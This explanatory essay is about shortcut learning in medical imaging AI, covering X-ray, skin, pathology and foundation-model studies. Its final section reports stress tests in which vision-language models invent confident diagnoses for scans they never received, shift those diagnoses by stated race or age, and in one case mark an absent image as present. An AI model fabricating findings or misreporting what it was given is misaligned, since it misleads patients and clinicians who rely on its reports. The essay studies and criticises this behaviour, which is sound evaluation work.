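The skin experiment used 12,027 cases from remote dermatology clinics in California and Hawaii. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. The network encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older people. These findings might suggest a shortcut, but changing the encoding of age had no clear effect on the unfairness (correlation −0.18, not significant, p = 0.07).

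If the curve is flat, the unfairness probably has another main cause, and removing age from the representation is unlikely to fix it. Acne may look different in older patients, the training data may include too few of their cases, or their labels or photographs may be worse. Gradient reversal would not help with any of these problems, but adding more examples of acne in older patients would help with some.

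But a flat curve is weak evidence that no shortcut exists. The acne correlation is almost as large as the −0.22 that Brown and colleagues treat as a shortcut for effusion, and a p-value near the threshold depends partly on how many networks the researchers train. The curve can also look flat because γ changed the encoding too little, or because some age groups are so small that the measure of unfairness is mostly noise. Separation would not detect a model that fails equally often in the young and the old but does well in middle age.

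For the label "abnormal" in the original X-ray data, the relationship was reversed, and networks that encoded age more strongly were fairer, perhaps because the ordinarily trained model used age too little. Removing age from that model could have made it less fair.

### Corrections that fail at a new hospital

These tests used films from the same sources as the training data. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also examined performance on data from new sources, using images from radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, including six collections of chest X-rays. Models used demographic information as a shortcut to classify disease, and those that encoded it more strongly had larger gaps in accuracy between groups. Training methods designed to correct this closed the gaps on data from the original source, but often not on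 data from new ones. The models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest in new settings.

A likely reason for the failures is that a correction balances the error rates for one hospital's mix of patients. If younger patients at another hospital have smaller effusions or poorer films, the error rates can diverge again even though the network hasn't changed.

The link between encoding and accuracy gaps is consistent with the results of Brown and colleagues, who also found that stronger encoding went with less fairness among effusion networks trained on the same original or biased data.

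### The dispute over removing the attribute

Yang and colleagues' results give some support to researchers who want representations that contain no information about age, sex or race. A model can't use information that its representation lacks, and nobody can later misuse the representation to infer a patient's race. Gradient reversal is meant to remove such information, but it reduced the effect of the biased X-ray data without eliminating it.

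Others object that removal lowers accuracy, and more for some groups than for others. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, cite two reasons from earlier work. The remaining features may be too noisy to predict the outcome well alone, as in the invented clinic, where the shadow alone can't distinguish a 56% risk from a 17% risk. Removal can also damage useful features related to the attribute. For example, a network that has to hide age might discard bone changes that matter for the diagnosis.

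Khani and Liang prove that accuracy can fall even when neither reason applies. In their simplest example, two genuine features determine the outcome, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, which adds no information once z₁ and z₂ are known. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many rules fit this example, and the model uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as common training methods tend to do.

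Without s, the model learns ŷ = 2z₁, for which the sum is 4. With s, it can learn ŷ = z₁ + s, for which the sum is only 2. Replacing s by its definition turns this rule into

ŷ = 2z₁ + αz₂.

The correct weight for z₂ is 2. The model without the spurious feature s gives it a weight of 0, because z₂ was zero in the training example, while the model with s gives it a weight of α. Removing s therefore increases the error if α is 1.5, which is closer to 2 than 0 is, and reduces the error if α is −1, which is farther away.

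With more features, the spurious feature s can predict one unseen feature well and another poorly. Removing s then harms groups whose members differ mainly in the feature it predicts well and helps groups whose members differ mainly in the other. Removing s may not help even when the data are balanced so that s and the outcome are unrelated. Removing one spurious feature can also make a model depend more on another. In Khani and Liang's experiment with photographs of celebrities, a network became more sensitive to earrings after they removed hair colour.

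The proof applies to linear models with more features than training examples, and the experiments used faces, online comments and handwritten digits rather than medical data. The proof still shows that removing an attribute isn't automatically safe. It also weakens one common argument for keeping one, because a drop in accuracy after removing age doesn't prove that age carried real information about risk.

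Part of the dispute over age disappears if the model leaves age out of its representation of the image and adds it in the last step. In the invented clinic, a model trained on data with the same prevalence at every age would give each patient with the shadow a risk of 41%. Adjusting for the prevalence at each age then changes this to 56% for an older patient and 17% for a younger one. A hospital where prevalence differs could enter its own figures, and a doctor could see how much age contributed.

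This works only if the disease looks the same on the films of older and younger patients, and if the rates for each age are correct. Recorded rates may be wrong because, like health-care costs, they depend on who gets care.

The choice is harder for race. Brown and colleagues treat race as a social category, and suggest that it may be appropriate to require that a model's predictions don't depend on such attributes. A model that met this standard for enlarged hearts would flag equal shares of Black and white patients. If the rates of 19.8% among Black patients and 11.5% among white patients are real, whatever their cause, the model would miss a larger share of the sick Black patients or raise more false alarms among white patients.

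### Finding the signal within the image

Two recent methods try to locate where in an image a model gets information about a patient's sex. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three networks of the same design. The first is the disease model under audit, the second was trained to predict the same disease on sex-balanced data, and the third predicts sex.

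For every test image, the method makes a heatmap from each network, divides it into blocks and ranks the blocks by importance. The median rank of each block over all images gives one profile per network. The profiles of the audited model and the sex network might agree simply because both networks look at the middle of the chest. The method therefore uses linear regression to subtract from each profile whatever the balanced model's profile predicts, and correlates the remainders:

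ρ = corr(e_audited, e_sex).

A high correlation means that the audited model gives more weight than the balanced model to areas that reveal sex, and less to areas that don't. Multiplying a block's two standardised remainders gives its contribution to the correlation, and a map of these products shows where the remainders agree.

The researchers tested this on a model for effusion. Its 10,000 training films were made up of 4,975 of women with an effusion, 4,975 of men without one, 25 of women without one and 25 of men with one. The correlation was about 0.9 for one network design and 0.8 for another, and it fell towards zero as they added more films that broke the pattern. For an Alzheimer's disease model trained on similarly skewed brain scans, the correlation was 0.89.

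A simple classifier could still predict sex from the effusion model's representation after balanced training, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.92 after skewed training. The correlation of the maps tracked the strength of the shortcut much better than the classifier's AUROC did.

On the chest films, the signal for sex was spread over much of the image, perhaps partly because breast tissue casts a wide shadow, and this spread makes the signal hard to remove. When the researchers weakened the model's response to the suspect areas and strengthened it elsewhere, accuracy in the group with the highest error rate rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for the other. The same method raised it from 21% to 75% for a network that predicted hair colour from photographs of faces, where the signs of sex are in specific places.

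A single map for a whole dataset can hide shortcuts that affect only some patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes a separate map for each image and sorts the maps into recurring patterns. On chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns centred on the breast shadow and areas below the lungs, while the disease patterns centred on the lungs. The accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.37 to 0.41 after skewed training and 0.10 to 0.12 after balanced training.

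The patterns also helped to find errors. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk of error. The top fifth contained considerably more than a fifth of the errors, so an auditor with little time could start there.

Both studies deliberately created strong skews, and neither method can discover an unrecorded attribute. Both methods need a model trained on balanced data for comparison, and a developer who has such a model could often use it instead. The audit is more useful when balancing would mean discarding many films, because it can indicate whether the imbalance does enough harm to justify discarding them.

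## Predicting tumour mutations from tissue slides

In most of the earlier cases, the misleading signal came from outside the disease, such as from a machine or a doctor's decision. The tumour itself can also mislead a model that examines cancer tissue, because several tumour traits tend to occur together.

Many cancer drugs work only on tumours with a particular molecular trait. Some, for instance, target tumours with a mutation in BRAF, a gene that helps control cell growth. Laboratories usually find such traits with genetic tests or antibody stains, which take time and money. But pathologists already examine nearly every tumour on a slide, as a thin slice of tissue stained pink and purple to make the cells visible. A model that could infer the mutation from the slide might replace the laboratory test, or at least show which patients need it first.

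A scanned slide can have billions of pixels, so a program cuts it into small squares called patches. A network turns each patch into a representation, and a second model, the aggregator, combines the representations into one prediction for the slide. The label comes from a laboratory test of the same tumour, so it is more objective than a billing code or a patient's medical costs. But even a perfect label doesn't determine which tissue feature the model learns to use.

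### Traits that occur together

The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and their colleagues compared leading methods for predicting molecular traits from slides. The models were often very accurate overall, but much of that accuracy came from features that are only correlated with the trait.

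Their main example is BRAF. BRAF mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which short repeated stretches of DNA change length because the cell no longer repairs certain copying errors. In colorectal cancer, MSI has visible signs, such as immune cells that have moved into the tumour. A model trained on BRAF labels can learn these signs and predict a mutation wherever they appear. Its predictions are accurate only as long as BRAF mutations and MSI occur together.

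The researchers tested for this by measuring accuracy within groups of patients who shared a trait, such as tumours with MSI or high-grade breast cancer. Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour tissue looks. Accuracy fell substantially within these groups. For some tasks, the models' accuracy was just over 80%, while predictions from tumour grade alone reached around 75%.

Pathologists already record the grade, so a model is worth using only if it adds information beyond the grade. The gap of about five points doesn't show whether a doctor who knows the grade would learn more from the model. To be informative to that doctor, the model has to distinguish between tumours of the same grade, which a test within strata measures.

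### Two models with the same score

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with colorectal cancer (the numbers are invented).

| | BRAF mutated | BRAF normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No MSI | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An "MSI detector" flags every tumour with MSI and no others, so it has learned nothing about BRAF itself. A "BRAF detector" responds to some visible effect of the BRAF mutation, and flags 60% of tumours with the mutation and 10% of those without it, whether or not they have MSI. The formula from the chest-drain example gives the AUROCs.

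| | MSI detector | BRAF detector |
|---|---|---|
| Mutated tumours flagged | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Normal tumours flagged | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| AUROC, all patients | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, patients with MSI | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, patients without MSI | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Over all patients, the two models perform equally well by every usual measure. Within each MSI stratum, the MSI detector gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC falls to chance, while the BRAF detector performs as well as it does over all patients. A real model would probably use signs of both MSI and BRAF mutation, so its AUROC would fall part of the way towards chance.

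Testing within strata requires recorded traits and enough patients in each group. If BRAF mutations were also correlated with an unrecorded trait, the BRAF detector might be relying on that trait. Differences can also remain within a stratum. Tumours of the same grade, for example, still vary in how abnormal they look, and a model could use that variation.

It is also debatable whether a model that relies on grade is using a shortcut. If a mutation makes a tumour more aggressive, a high grade is partly an effect of the mutation, as lung opacity is an effect of COVID-19. Comparing only tumours of the same grade would then hide a real sign of the mutation. But many other mutations can make a tumour aggressive, so grade is poor evidence for any one of them. A doctor who treated it as proof could prescribe the wrong drug.

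### Why a new hospital may not expose the shortcut

The link between BRAF and MSI arises from how tumours develop rather than from hospital practices. If another hospital's patients have these traits in similar proportions, the MSI detector will score about 0.75 there too and pass external validation. Better scanners or standardised staining wouldn't expose the problem, and might make the signs of MSI easier to detect.

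The link disappears when doctors use the model on patients already sorted by MSI. Suppose the hospital tests every colorectal tumour for MSI in the laboratory, then uses the model to look for BRAF mutations in the 150 tumours that have it. The MSI detector flags all 150 and is right about 60, which is no better than assigning each of them a 40% risk. It misses all 40 mutations among the other 850 tumours. In Bellamy and colleagues' terms, the path from BRAF to the visible signs runs through MSI, and selecting patients by MSI blocks that path.

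The shortcut would also fail in a type of cancer where the two traits rarely occur together. The University of Warwick team concludes that these models shouldn't replace molecular tests yet, but may be useful for research, screening candidates in drug development and deciding which patients need attention first. It also wants developers to test models within subgroups and against simple clinical baselines before considering routine use.

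### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Like the chest X-ray models, pathology models can rely on signs of which hospital an image came from. Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper, names surgical technique as another cause of variation between centres.

Foundation models can also have this problem, even though they train on millions of slides from many places. Their pretraining is usually self-supervised, which means that they learn from the images themselves, without diagnoses. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that such methods are designed to capture any differences in the data, including technical ones. The network is not trained to treat the shape of a nucleus as more important than the shade of the stain.

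*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found distinct hospital signatures in these models' representations. The signatures dominated the distances between images and remained after stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of slides from different laboratories to match. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the medical centre was easier to predict than the cancer type from the representations of ten models. When classifiers built on these representations got the cancer type wrong, the errors came from confusion with images of other cancers from the same centre.

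Kömen and colleagues then built PathoROB, a public benchmark for this kind of failure. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, it contains around 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes such as normal tissue and types of cancer. They tested 20 foundation models and found robustness deficits in all of them. Simple classifiers could identify a patch's hospital from the models' representations with 88% to 98% accuracy.

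Some models' representations were organised more by centre than by biology. On images from two Dutch centres, Phikon-v2's representations formed one main group per centre, each containing both tumour and normal tissue. Those of another model, Virchow2, were divided first into tumour and normal tissue, then by centre. BIFOLD describes a classifier that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue and classified a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal with high confidence.

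### The robustness index

PathoROB measures how well classifiers built on a representation hold up, how the representation forms clusters, and whether the images closest to each other share their biology or their centre. The last of these measures is called the robustness index. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) gives the original form of the index. For each image, the researchers find the k images with the most similar representations (they use k = 25) and calculate

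R = (neighbours of the same biological class) / (neighbours from the same centre).

Suppose a tumour patch has 25 nearest neighbours. Fifteen are tumour patches, five of them from the same centre, and ten are normal patches, eight of them from the same centre. So 15 neighbours share its class and 13 share its centre, which gives R = 15/13, or about 1.15. A value above 1 means that biology influences which images are close together more than the centre does.

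The ratio R depends on the mix of images as well as the model. In a collection with two classes and ten centres of equal size, randomly chosen neighbours would share a class half of the time and a centre a tenth of the time, so R would be about 5 even for a representation that contained no information. Kömen and colleagues therefore balanced their datasets. One of them has equal numbers of classes and centres, so random neighbours would give a ratio of about 1. The original ratio is also less informative when many neighbours share both class and centre, because they add to both the numerator and the denominator and pull the ratio towards 1.

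Of the ten models in the 2025 study, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, and only slightly. PathoROB's scores are on a different scale. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, cites scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models, none of which was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692), but they also differed in other ways, so the amount of data may not fully explain this. BIFOLD reports that models trained on both images and text also did well, perhaps because a pathologist's description covers the tissue and rarely mentions the scanner.

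Aignostics, a company whose researchers helped build PathoROB, has used the benchmark to present its own new model as robust, so other measures of robustness are useful. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applies a different measure to 20 models on three benchmarks. The models' rankings were similar across the benchmarks (a correlation of about 0.90), which suggests that the differences between models don't depend much on the choice of images.

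### Tying the centre to the diagnosis by degrees

A representation can contain the centre without causing errors, as the photoacoustic devices showed. To measure the harm for whole slides, *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) ties the centre to the diagnosis more and more strongly, as Bender and colleagues did with their devices. The measure of association is Cramér's V. For a table with two diagnoses and two centres, where a and b are the slides of one diagnosis from each centre and c and d those of the other, it is

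V = |ad − bc| / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

The study used five levels of V, from 0 to 1. With 100 tumour slides, 100 normal slides and two centres of equal size, the levels would look like this.

| V | Tumour slides from centre A / B | Normal slides from centre A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 0.5 | 75 / 25 | 25 / 75 |
| 1 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |

At V = 1, the centre and the diagnosis correspond exactly, so training does not favour classifiers that use the tissue over those that use the centre. The more a model relies on the centre, the more its performance should fall as V rises.

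The study tested six foundation models, freezing their representations and training only the aggregator. With one common aggregator, CONCH, which was trained on images and text, had an average robustness score of 85.0 over four datasets, compared with 72.2 for Virchow2 and 67.3 for KAIKO. Virchow2 had the best single-patch index in 2025, so a good index doesn't guarantee robust predictions for whole slides.

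The researchers also tried ComBat, a standard correction that shifts and rescales each feature so that its mean and spread match across centres. It hardly changed the average scores. With another aggregator, it raised CONCH's score from 66.2 to 74.0 on a breast-cancer metastasis dataset but lowered it from 90.5 to 86.1 on a set of breast tumours.

Such corrections can do harm, partly because centres differ in their patients as well as their machines. For example, a feature might be 1 in every tumour patch and 0 in every normal one at two hospitals, A and B. If 80% of A's patches and 20% of B's show tumour, the feature's average is 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B. Subtracting each hospital's average gives tumour patches a value of 0.2 at A and 0.8 at B, although they had the same value before. A tumour patch from A and a normal patch from B, which were 1 apart, are now 0.4 apart. More careful versions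 of the correction account for the diagnosis, but they only work if it is known.

### Attempts to remove the signature

Zhang and Luber (2025), in *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, left the foundation model unchanged and trained a small network, called a projection, to transform its representations. They used gradient reversal, which Brown and colleagues had used on age, to reduce information about the hospital while keeping the information needed to distinguish two types of breast cancer, ductal and lobular. The images came from four hospitals in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour samples. These are the AUROCs for a foundation model called UNI.

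| Method | Recognising the hospital | Ductal or lobular cancer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| Colour distortion | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.450 | 0.470 |
| Adversarial projection | 0.579 | 0.961 |

Canonical correlation analysis, which maps patches from different hospitals into a shared space, removed diagnostic information along with the hospital signal. The projection, by contrast, kept most of the diagnostic information, and its loss of 0.021 is within the variation between test runs. A weak reversal left much of the hospital signal in place, and a very strong one damaged the diagnostic information.

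In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, a later conference paper, Zhang (2026) claims that the approach maintains or improves disease classification. In the 2025 results, this is roughly true of accuracy, which rose for some models and fell for others. But the AUROC for cancer type fell slightly for all nine pathology models that allow a fair comparison.

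The diagnostic task was also easier than real diagnosis. The researchers sampled 500 patches from each of 80 slides and kept only the 4,029 that another foundation model, CONCH, had confidently assigned to the correct cancer type. CONCH's own score of 1.00 is therefore meaningless, and even a network that had never trained on pathology images scored 0.93. Losing subtle information might reduce performance only slightly on these patches but more on ambiguous tissue. The cross-validation kept each slide's patches together but didn't hold out a whole hospital, so these scores don't show how well the projection would work at a hospital outside the original four.

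Other groups have retrained the foundation models themselves. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that representations from different hospitals have similar distributions. This worked better than training a projection on fixed representations. The robustness index also improved, although the researchers calculated it over all the hospitals in the data, including those not used in the retraining.

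*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses contrastive training, which rewards a network for giving similar representations to images that belong together. The robustness index rose for every model, by 0.048 to 0.366, and tended towards about 0.9. Models that were initially less robust gained the most. On TCGA, however, the share of neighbouring images with the same class fell slightly.

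### What the remaining signal may mean

In Zhang and Luber's experiment, the near-chance AUROC of 0.579 for recognising the hospital doesn't prove that the information is gone. The hospital classifier was trained alongside the projection, which was trained to make it fail, and the classifier may have stopped working. It got 21.7% of patches right, while always choosing the largest hospital would have got 30%. Its F1 score of 0.088 is almost exactly what a classifier gets by assigning every patch to one hospital. For another foundation model, MUSK, the AUROC was exactly 0.5 in every test run, as it would be if the classifier gave every patch the same answer.

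A better check is to freeze the finished projection and train a new hospital classifier on its output, as Brown and colleagues did for age. If the new classifier reached 0.9, the output would still contain information about the hospital that the original classifier had missed, and a diagnostic model built on the same output might use it. For Phikon-v2, even the original classifier reached 0.763 after the correction, down from 0.992.

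Some of the remaining signal may be harmless. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), the researchers subtracted each hospital's average from its representations of stomach tissue. The accuracy of a simple hospital classifier fell from 0.910 to 0.709, compared with 0.52 for always guessing the most common hospital. A stronger correction, which also equalised how the features vary together, reduced the accuracy below 0.6 but brought no gain on the medical task. The remaining differences identified the hospital but evidently had little effect on the diagnosis.

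Part of the signal may also be biology that a doctor would want to keep. A hospital that treats more advanced cancers will have different tissue on its slides, however well it standardises its stain. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* found a severe case of this problem in brain scans, where the task was to outline anatomical structures. The researchers removed the directions that identified the site from the representation at all five stages of the network. On scans from new sites, the overlap between predicted and true outlines, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.83, so the directions that identified the site also carried anatomy. Tissue slides may behave differently, but the result is a good reason not to treat 0.5 as the target for every hospital classifier.

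Testing the diagnostic model at hospitals that had no part in the correction would give more useful evidence than any of these scores. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted medical foundation models after pretraining. The reviewers could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them (24.5%), and only ten reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

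None of these corrections would fix the MSI detector, because its signal doesn't depend on the hospital. If developers had laboratory results for MSI status, they could use the same projection to remove it from the representation used to predict BRAF. As with removing age, this could reduce accuracy, and it would also remove any visible signs that the two traits share. If BRAF has no visible signs of its own, the corrected model would do no better than chance, and the patient would still need the laboratory test.

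## Language models that diagnose without looking at the scan

The pathology models received only an image, so whatever they learned had to be visible in it. General vision-language models such as GPT-5 and Gemini take both text and images. When a user attaches a chest X-ray and asks about it, the model can draw on the X-ray, the question and its medical knowledge. It can therefore ignore the X-ray and answer from the text, a shortcut that image classifiers don't have.

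Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Mirage*, a Stanford preprint posted in March. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to birds, and sent them to language models without the pictures. A sound answer would point out that the image is missing. According to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*, they tested 12 models. These included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, the models confidently described the absent picture more than 60% of the time, which the researchers call a mirage. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described the absent picture 90% to 100% of the time.

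GPT-5 reported clear lungs and a normal heart on a chest X-ray it had not been given. Gemini-3-Pro, also without an image, diagnosed an acute stroke and named the affected artery. The researchers then asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five types of medical image, without supplying any of the images. Disease diagnoses outnumbered normal findings and refusals, and heart attack and melanoma were among the most common.

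### Scores with and without images

Asadi and colleagues then tested four models on six public benchmarks (sets of test questions with an answer key), once with the images and once without. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The published counts for three of the models give these accuracies on a microscopy benchmark (MicroVQA, 1,042 questions) and a medical one (MedXpertQA-MM, 2,000 questions).

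| Model | MicroVQA, no images | MicroVQA, images | MedXpertQA-MM, no images | MedXpertQA-MM, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 49.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 37.9% | 77.8% |

With five options per question, random guessing would give 20% accuracy. Asadi and colleagues claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them, but their own results for Gemini-3-Pro contradict this. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, the gain from images was also slightly larger than the score without them.

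The prompts in these runs told the model that it had to choose an option, so it could not decline to answer. The scores therefore measure how well the model can answer from the text alone. The 200 open questions are better evidence of how readily a model invents an image.

### How the wording gives the answer away

A question may describe the patient's symptoms, offer wrong options that are easy to rule out, or concern a disease so common that guessing it is likely to be right. The question may also have been in the model's training data, since the benchmarks are public. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned something about that benchmark's questions.

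Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about chest X-rays from the wording alone. They trained Qwen2.5, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every large vision-language model in the comparison, and the average radiologist by more than 10%. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it had probably not seen the test questions. The result shows that ReXVQA can be answered from patterns in its text, but not that the larger models answer it that way, since they had no such training on the benchmark.

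*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation of why ordinary training tolerates this. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. With cross-entropy loss, the lowest average loss a model can reach from the question alone is H(A | Q), and the lowest with the image as well is H(A | Q, V). Training can therefore reward the use of the image by at most

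H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

Suppose the wording of a set of yes/no questions points to the right answer 99% of the time. A model that ignores the images can then reduce its loss to 0.08 bits per question, compared with 1 bit for random guessing. Reading the images perfectly could reduce the loss by only another 0.08 bits, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't change that.

The training data also never contain a missing or mismatched image, so nothing penalises a model for inventing an image. The paper's hypothesis is that the model invents the kind of image that is likely given its training data. People mostly publish images that show something noteworthy, which would explain the many diseases in Gemini-3-Pro's answers. The argument shows that a model that ignores images can do well in training, but not that training will produce such a model. The models in the table do better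 with images, so they do use them to some extent.

### Removing the image or swapping it

Comparing scores with and without the image is an easy way to detect this kind of shortcut, and it works on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. It resembles the baseline in the pneumonia study, where the researchers scored films by hospital alone. The result depends on the prompt, though. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model that answers as if it had the image uses cues that it doesn't use when openly guessing. The guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. Still, developers who screen questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some that can be answered without the image.

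One proposed way to clean a benchmark is to discard every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, partly because models sometimes guess correctly. If three models guess independently among five options on a question that needs the image, at least one will be right 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the time, so the procedure would also discard about half of the valid questions.

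Cleaning also leaves behind questions whose wording points to a wrong option. On the cleaned MicroVQA, the three models scored 15% to 23% with images, which is about chance, but this selection makes them look worse at reading images than they are. On the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM, they scored 39% to 52%. Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the cleaned scores as absolute.

Removing the image shows what a model can do without it, which may differ from what the model does with it. A stress test by Gu and co-workers, first posted as a preprint (Gu, 2025), comes closer to measuring the latter. *Nature Medicine* published the work in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The team removed images, reordered the answer options, replaced the wrong options with others, and swapped the images while keeping the text.

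Reordering the options should not affect accuracy, because their order has no medical meaning. New wrong options will lower the accuracy of a model that works by elimination. If a swapped image makes another option correct, a model that relies on the wording will keep the old answer. The leading models of 2025 could often answer correctly with key inputs removed, yet very small changes to the prompt could change their answers, and they supported their answers with convincing but flawed reasoning. The team also compared the benchmarks using criteria developed with clinicians, and found that popular ones differ widely in what they measure.

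### Diagnoses from a stated age, sex and race

In *Hearsay*, a Carnegie Mellon study from July, Vohra (2026) tested what an invented diagnosis depends on. Each prompt referred to an attachment that did not exist and asked for a description and a final diagnosis of "my" chest X-ray, brain MRI or skin mole. Twelve of the 13 versions also included a sentence such as "I am a 65-year-old white man", which varied by age (two options), sex (two) and race (white, Black or brown). Vohra sent each version 100 times per image type to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a total of 11,700 responses. The models filled in a form and could leave the diagnosis blank.

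The models invented a diagnosis in an average of 18% of responses, according to The National, an Emirati newspaper that interviewed Vohra. The rates in the study imply that GPT-5.4 did so in nearly half of its responses, Claude in about 4% and Gemini in fewer than 1%. The table gives the most common diagnosis in some of the versions.

| Stated patient | Missing image | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
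|---|---|---|---|
| None | chest X-ray | none | pneumonia, 7% |
| Black man, 32 | chest X-ray | sarcoidosis, 43% | sarcoidosis, 77% |
| White man, 32 | chest X-ray | none | collapsed lung, 54% |
| White woman, 32 | brain MRI | none | multiple sclerosis, 72% |
| White man, 65 | skin mole | melanoma, 94% | melanoma, 40% |
| Black man, 65 | skin mole | none | seborrhoeic keratosis (a benign growth), 58% |

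Vohra measured the effect of the added sentence by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the answers with it (P) and without it (N),

JSD = H(M) − [H(P) + H(N)] / 2,

where M is the average of the two distributions. It is 0 if the answers are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. For Claude and the mole, all the answers without the sentence were refusals, and with it 94% were melanoma and 6% refusals. So M is 47% melanoma and 53% refusal, and the divergence is 0.997 − (0.327 + 0) / 2 = 0.83. Rephrasing the same request produced a divergence of at most 0.08.

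However, Claude's effect disappeared when the prompt said "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole". Claude then declined all 100 times for the same 65-year-old white man. The change hardly affected GPT-5.4. For a 65-year-old brown woman, the description that had affected it most, it named seborrhoeic keratosis 62% of the time with "mole" and 65% with "lesion". A test that used only one wording could therefore have missed the effect in Claude by chance.

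In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no image but still entered a disease in the diagnosis field. A person reading the whole response might notice this, but hospital software that copies only the diagnosis field would leave out the acknowledgment. Checking the field for whether an image was present wouldn't help, because Claude had filled it in with "true" every time.

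### When prior risk replaces the scan

Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that usually affects the lungs, is more common in Black Americans. A doctor is right to consider these differences. The scan should then multiply the patient's odds of disease by a factor called the likelihood ratio. In the clinic with older and younger patients, the shadow multiplied the odds by five. Without a scan, the only available estimate is the average risk of people who fit the patient's description.

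Suppose that among people sent for a chest X-ray, 3% of group A and 1% of group B have disease S, while 2% of both groups have disease T (the numbers are invented). A model that must pick the most likely disease without seeing the X-ray will diagnose S for everyone in group A and T for everyone in group B. It will be wrong about 97% of group A, and it will diagnose S only in group A even though the risk there is just three times as high. With an X-ray, the probability of S might rise to 38% for one patient in group A (a likelihood ratio of 20) and fall to 0.3% for another (a ratio of 0.1). A model that answers from the description alone can't tell these two patients apart.

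If the groups are equally large, such a model still reaches an AUROC of 0.63 for disease S overall, because most cases are in group A. Within each group it scores 0.5. The prior risk is a shortcut, just as the hospital was for pneumonia, even though the risk is real and may be the same in every hospital.

The 77% for sarcoidosis is the share of responses that named it, which is a poor measure of the probability GPT-5.4 assigned to it. The National reports that the disease affects 10 to 60 people in 100,000, so a model that names it for most young Black patients without a film will nearly always be wrong. Vohra points out that the study can't distinguish a correct estimate of prior risk from prejudice in the training text, since both would produce these answers. Claude switched from melanoma to refusal at the word "lesion", which is hard to explain by prior risk alone because the patient's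 risk factors had not changed.

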